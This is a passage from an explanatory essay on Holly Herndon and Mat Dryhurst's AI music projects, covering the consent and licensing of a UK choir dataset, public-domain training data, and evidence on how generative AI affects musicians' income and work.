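Herndon and Dryhurst wrote a songbook that covers all the phonemes of English, for the same reason that Herndon had sung odd phrases for Holly+. They took it to 15 community choirs around the UK. At each session, eight soloists wearing headset microphones stood in a circle, surrounded by the rest of the choir, and there were more microphones in the room. The artists then trained models on the recordings with researchers at IRCAM, a French music research institute, and engineers from Stability AI.

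Jennifer Ding, a data steward, explained the process to the singers in video calls and ran a survey. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people training one. Over 92% were interested in credit for their choir, and 34% in individual credit. Some disliked having their singing called "data" and described the word as "dehumanising".

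The singers also voted on licence terms through Polis, an online tool that groups voters by which short statements they agree or disagree with. Two of the three groups were wary of public sharing and commercial use, but 90% of voters agreed to share the recordings with anyone who followed the licence, and around 80% supported non-commercial sharing with credit to the choirs.

Only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted, so 90% means about 33 people. The low turnout fits the conclusion Herndon gave Adobe, that people don't want to think about "microdetails" or different uses of their data, "but they like being asked." The survey fits it less well, because the singers gave quite different answers depending on who would use the recordings, and Ding and colleagues concluded that the use may matter more than the sharing.

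The trust wasn't fully independent either. The singers signed agreements with a Serpentine company, so the body that represented them belonged to the gallery that commissioned the exhibition. Serpentine Arts Technologies' own report, *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025), puts "Trust" in quotation marks. The summary in Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* mentions challenges with participatory decision-making and legal constraints.

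Herndon told Adobe that "we ended up putting most recordings into the public domain", meaning that anyone may use them without permission or payment. But the licence published for the UK choirs' recordings (Serpentine, 2025) allows only non-commercial use, can be revoked, and forbids users to pass the recordings on or to extract the soloists. Commercial users must ask Serpentine, which may refuse. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* lists 483 recordings but offers only a compressed preview for download. Herndon's statement therefore doesn't describe the terms the UK singers got, though she may have meant recordings from a later project that she had also just been talking about.

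### Starmirror and the public domain

That later project was *Starmirror*, which ran at the KW Institute for Contemporary Art in Berlin until January 2026 and then went to Düsseldorf. In Mackay's *Artificial Means Human-made*, an interview from the Berlin show, Dryhurst said that all the works on display were in the public domain. Visitors could join guided singing sessions and add their voices to a public choral dataset.

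The exhibition also used PD40M, Spawning's dataset of 40 million public-domain images. Dryhurst called it "basically all of them", which is doubtful, because Meyer and colleagues were still looking for more sources when they described an earlier collection of 38 million. They also warned that the earlier collection leaned towards Western and older material. Most of its images came from museums, libraries and similar institutions, and the rest from Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist. The team checked the image links against the Do Not Train Registry and found that nobody had opted any out.

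Spawning wanted to use such images to train Public Diffusion, an image generator that would not rely on the work of unwilling artists. In Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, Meyer said the team had found about ten pictures of corgis in the dataset, too few for the model to learn to draw one. He thought that about 600 pictures would be enough to teach it something new. The *Starmirror* app was a partial remedy, meant to send people out to photograph whatever the public domain lacked.

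Meyer hoped to release the model the following year for anyone to download. At the time of the Berlin show it was still in training, and Herndon described it to Adobe as something Spawning was "looking into". It does not appear to have been released.

### Whether contributors can earn

At DLD, Herndon proposed that developers train a base model on public-domain data and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller dataset that belongs to an artist or group. The owners of the smaller dataset would be paid.

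Source.Plus was supposed to give artists control over the data that trains AI. Spawning's *Announcing Source.Plus* describes a site where developers can search and download nearly 40 million free images, with paid collections to follow at prices set by the artists. Spawning later added a plan for style plug-ins. An illustrator would fine-tune the image model Public Diffusion on her own drawings, fans would subscribe to the resulting plug-in, and she would keep most of the fees.

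The plan is coherent, but it needs a finished base model. Meyer's figure of 600 pictures also points to a problem. If an illustrator can make a plug-in of her style from that many, a stranger who has saved 600 of her drawings can make a free one. Her income would then depend on loyal fans or legal enforcement.

A singer who gives a new recording to the public domain can no longer charge anyone for using it. The largest AI companies can use it on the same terms as a student, and they have far more computing power to exploit it. Little income is lost when the composer is Hildegard of Bingen, the twelfth-century abbess whose music *Starmirror* drew on. Giving work away may also suit Herndon, who earns commissions from museums, but a session singer who lives on recording fees would give up something she might have sold.

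There is little evidence so far that any of these arrangements pays much. Herndon told Klein that sales of Holly+ works had made "a small profit", enough to keep building tools. Spawning appears not to have published what artists have earned through Source.Plus. The UK choirs at least kept some bargaining power, since a company that wants their recordings for a commercial product still has to negotiate.

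## What AI will do to musicians' work and to authorship

Even if artists win control over their voices and recordings, fewer people may want to hire them. Herndon thinks AI will change what artists do rather than replace them, and her reasons start from what AI is made of.

### Collective intelligence

In a November 2018 post quoted in Jacobin's *Holly Herndon's Revolutionary AI Music*, Herndon called "collective intelligence" a more useful term than AI. She wrote that the technology was often just people's labour and data "harnessed to produce value by a few", while stories about sentient robots distracted everyone else.

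By 2024, Herndon sounded warmer about AI. On The Ezra Klein Show, she placed it in the same lineage as group singing, as a way for people to make something bigger than themselves, and said it deserved to be celebrated.

The term describes music models well, because nearly everything they can do comes from recordings of people. It is less useful for deciding who gets paid. Klein thought the public had a stronger claim on something built from a commons than on something a few engineers had invented, but he pointed out that AI companies use the collective argument to keep the profits. Herndon replied with her middle ground between open use and strict control, which does not settle how anyone would divide the money.

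Dividing royalties by contribution looks very hard. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) estimates how much each of 22 creators' catalogues influenced a music model. The estimates were so noisy that royalties based on them would have varied largely by chance. Assuming a typical level of risk aversion, all 22 creators would have been better off with a fixed fee. Closing even half the gap between royalties and the fixed fee would take a 25- to 40-fold improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio.

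Twenty-two catalogues is a small sample, but a fixed fee would suit Herndon's idea quite well because it would pay people for contributing to the collective, without anyone having to work out which of them a particular song came from.

### The lone genius

Herndon told Scientific American that the twentieth century tied art to an individual genius whose touch gives an object value. She said in her interview with Mackay that AI "explodes this lone genius myth" because a model is so obviously the work of many people. Dryhurst gave the example of Rod Temperton, who wrote several of Michael Jackson's best-known songs but whom few listeners could name. Nobody wanted 60 names on a record cover, so the music was released as Michael Jackson's. Dryhurst expects future models to help people see how many others were involved.

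Temperton is good evidence that famous records are collaborations. But he had a songwriting credit and earned royalties from it, while the people whose work is in a typical training set get neither.

AI can also make music more solitary. Herndon told Mackay that the old industry paid many people to do different jobs, and that the internet turned everyone into "a solo agent". Xania Monet, an AI-generated gospel singer, seems to continue that trend. Telisha Jones, a poet in Mississippi, created Monet to turn her poems into songs. The *Billboard* journalist Kristin Robinson said on Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026) that Jones doesn't really know how to produce a finished song herself. Most poets in her position would once have needed a singer, a producer and probably a band.

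Herndon still hires people for her own projects. She brought in the lighting designer Bianca Peruzzi for *Starmirror* and thought the show was "a thousand times better" for it. But she chose to hire Peruzzi, and using AI did not require her to.

### Protocol art

If a model can produce endless songs, making any one of them matters less as a creative act. Herndon and Dryhurst therefore make what they call protocol art, in which the main creative act is setting the rules, data and model used to make the works. Herndon told Scientific American that this act happens "upstream of media generation".

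For *Starmirror*, they began with a model of Hildegard of Bingen's compositions, which each have a single melodic line. They added rules so that the model could write several lines at once in her style, then rearranged the results and gave them to human singers. Separately, they released a sculpture with the files people needed to generate their own versions.

In ArtReview's *What Is Post-AI Art?*, a discussion from November 2025, Dryhurst said it would be hard to name anyone traditionally called an artist among the people who made the most consequential creative decisions of the past 15 years. He and Herndon were planning an exhibition around protocols that would include many people from outside art.

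Some of these practices are older than Herndon's account suggests. Starting in the late 1960s, the American artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people carried out. In the 1970s, the composer Laurie Spiegel wrote a program that generated harmonies in the manner of Bach. Spiegel told Science Friday that writing prompts might be becoming an art form, but that it is a very indirect way to make music compared with playing an instrument.

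Protocol art also doesn't get rid of the individual author. Herndon and Dryhurst's names are on the exhibitions, and arguably the genius now lies in the rules they set. The UK choirs who sang for *The Call* mostly wanted credit for their choir, so they at least still cared whose name was on the work.

### "Training our replacement"

Klein told Herndon that many people in the media would hear "all media is training data" as a threat. He compared artists to factory workers who have to train their cheaper replacements.

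Herndon replied, "I think that we won't be replaced." She said that art is a conversation that belongs to a time and place, and that nobody confuses a poster of the *Mona Lisa* with the *Mona Lisa*. She conceded that a single image might carry less weight once media is infinite, but thought an artist's role in giving it meaning would matter even more.

This is a good defence of the *Mona Lisa*, but it is little help to a painter who hoped to sell a picture to a café, because the café can hang the poster instead. Herndon's answer was about the meaning of art and didn't address Klein's question about people's jobs.

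She also sees AI as one more step in a long series that includes musical notation, the printing press, the organ, recording and the synthesizer. Duke University's *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In* objects to arguments of this kind. The camera threatened portrait painters, but nobody built it out of their paintings, whereas the song generator Suno was trained on the work of musicians who had never agreed to it.

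Recording is probably the closest precedent on Herndon's list. When sound films arrived in the late 1920s, one recorded orchestra could play in every cinema at once, so cinemas dismissed the orchestras that had accompanied silent films. Music survived, but many of the players lost their jobs.

### Whether listeners need a person

Klein based his other challenge on his experiments with AI friends and therapists. Their messages were good, but he never went back to them. He argued that a friend's company means something partly because the friend could have stayed away. He felt similarly about Holly+ singing "Jolene", which he thought was a cool project but not one he would keep listening to.

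Herndon more or less agreed. She hadn't released "Jolene" on an album because it was less interesting than *PROTO*. She recalled that after a 2019 concert in New York, someone told her they had enjoyed the show but couldn't see what it had to do with AI. She took this as the biggest compliment she could get, because she had wanted people to notice the singers. Her reply explains why she keeps people in her work, but it doesn't show that music without people will fail.

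Some experimental evidence supports them. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports a study by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes in which the label reduced engagement even when humans had made the music. It also describes work by economists in Kiel and Hamburg, who found that people would pay less for AI music once they knew its origin. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop.

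Both effects depend on listeners knowing that a song was made with AI, and they often don't. In a survey of 9,000 people that the French streaming service Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one, though three songs make for a rough test. Spotify now lets artists declare how they used AI (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated*), but artists who would lose listeners by doing so have a reason not to. Robinson said that a "shocking number" of professional songwriters and producers had told her, mostly off the record, that they use Suno in writing sessions.

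### Which musicians the argument covers

Herndon's argument works best for artists who already have an audience. Their fans want music from a particular person, and many will pay to see that person on stage. In *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era*, de Rijk and Prey (2026) describe interviews with musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea. Most of them thought AI could not replace human musicians, because it lacked authenticity and emotion and couldn't perform live.

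A new musician first has to get noticed. CHICKA dee, a singer-songwriter in South Korea, told de Rijk and Prey that she felt there was "no room for me as an artist" if AI could find in a second the sound she had spent months looking for.

The argument hardly covers session and backing singers, who sing on other people's records for a fee. A producer who needs three harmony parts for a chorus is paying for the sound, and few listeners will know who sang them. Herndon's work shows how good the AI substitutes are getting, since Holly+ could perform runs by Maria Arnal that Herndon could never sing herself.

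Composers of background music are in a similar position. Klein brought up Endel, an app that generates endless music for sleep or concentration, and said he wouldn't think much of it if he heard it on a Spotify playlist. Herndon expected such products to become less bland as they learned each listener's taste, and she expected some listeners to get bored and want a challenge. She may be right about listeners, but better-tailored generated music would be worse for people who compose background music. In a 2026 survey of video creators, musicians and marketers by Berklee, the American music college, about 19% named generative AI as a source of music for their videos. Some of them would otherwise have used free library tracks, so the figure doesn't measure lost commissions.

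Herndon's argument helps experimental musicians more, because their audiences tend to care about who made a piece and why. She thinks these musicians' main problem is how streaming pays them.

### Payment by the play

Herndon told Klein that streaming had been devastating for some musicians because it made everything follow "the same economic logic as pop music". A lot of experimental music is about an idea, and a listener may need to hear it only once. She would prefer people to pay for music more as they do for films, with a higher price for access.

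If 2,000 people each listen once to an experimental album with eight tracks, the 16,000 plays would earn about $53 at a third of a cent each. If each listener had paid $5 to hear it, they would have spent $10,000 in total. A pop song with 2,000 listeners can make up some of the difference because each may play it 50 times.

She is right about the arithmetic, but she didn't explain to Klein how to do the harder part, which is getting people to pay $5 when their subscription already gives them most of the world's music.

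Herndon and Dryhurst think many fears about AI are really about today's internet. Speaking to Scientific American, Herndon mentioned the attention economy and the difficulty of being a creator. Dryhurst told Mackay that many people's concerns were "cathartic complaints about the platform economy".

The incomes de Rijk and Prey report give this some support. They surveyed 1,198 professional and aspiring musicians in March 2025, when far less AI music was reaching streaming services than now. About 26% had earned nothing from music in the previous year, and another 29% had earned less than €1,000. Although 81% considered streaming important to their careers, a quarter got no more than 5% of their income from it, and over half didn't know or wouldn't say what share came from streaming. The researchers recruited partly through social media advertising, and 84% of respondents released their own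 music, so the survey provides little evidence about session players.

AI didn't cause most of this poverty, but it can still make matters worse. A singer who loses a job to a voice model has a complaint about AI that a better internet wouldn't resolve.

### What streaming figures show

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. According to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks get only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Typically, someone uploads a track and has bots play it to collect royalties.

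Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI music's low share of listening to the company's policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean that people don't want AI music. The share has also grown since November 2025, when it was about 0.5%, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*.

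So far the direct cost to musicians' royalties looks small. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify and Apple Music pay pro rata, so an artist with 1% of the streams gets 1% of the royalties. If AI tracks took 3% of streams and the service paid out on all of them, a musician who used to earn €1,000 would get €970. If 85% of those AI streams were fraudulent and the service excluded them from royalties, she would lose less than €5.

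Some AI acts have found audiences. The Velvet Sundown, a band with AI-generated music and pictures, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025. Xania Monet's songs climbed *Billboard*'s gospel charts that year, and Jones reportedly signed a multi-million-dollar record deal. In January 2026, three songs by Sienna Rose, a soul singer who is almost certainly AI-generated, were on Spotify's U.S. Viral 50 chart. Robinson noticed that such acts tend to work in fairly formulaic genres. These acts show that a song can succeed without a human singer, though Monet has a human writer whose story listeners can follow.

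None of these figures measures fees or commissions. Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks, so if a producer replaces three backing singers with a voice model on an otherwise human single, its streams still count as human. Music for an advertisement may never appear on Deezer. Session singers could lose most of their work while the AI share of streams stayed at 1%.

### Lost work

The most quoted estimate of musicians' losses is a forecast from a study for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, which put nearly 25% of creators' revenues at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters and composers, surveyed more than 2,630 members and found that 79% were worried about competition from AI music (Harteam Moore, 2026, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*).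 They may well be right to worry, but the survey isn't evidence that they have lost work.

The evidence is better for visual artists. In a British report covered by The Independent, nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of generative AI. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing art. Those who drew subjects that attracted more AI images, such as popular game characters, cut their uploads more than the others did. This comparison helps separate the effect of AI from changes that affected the whole site. But uploads don't measure income, and musicians can perform live, which gives them some protection that illustrators lack.

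The most encouraging figures for musicians come from a survey by Moises, which sells AI music tools, and Water & Music, a music research firm. Among AI users who earn money from music, 26% said AI had increased their income, under 4% said it had reduced it, and 56% reported no change. These figures exclude musicians who don't use AI, such as a backing singer who has lost work to it. Another answer may indirectly reflect such losses, since 19.7% of the 1,021 AI users said AI had helped them spend less on studio time or session musicians.
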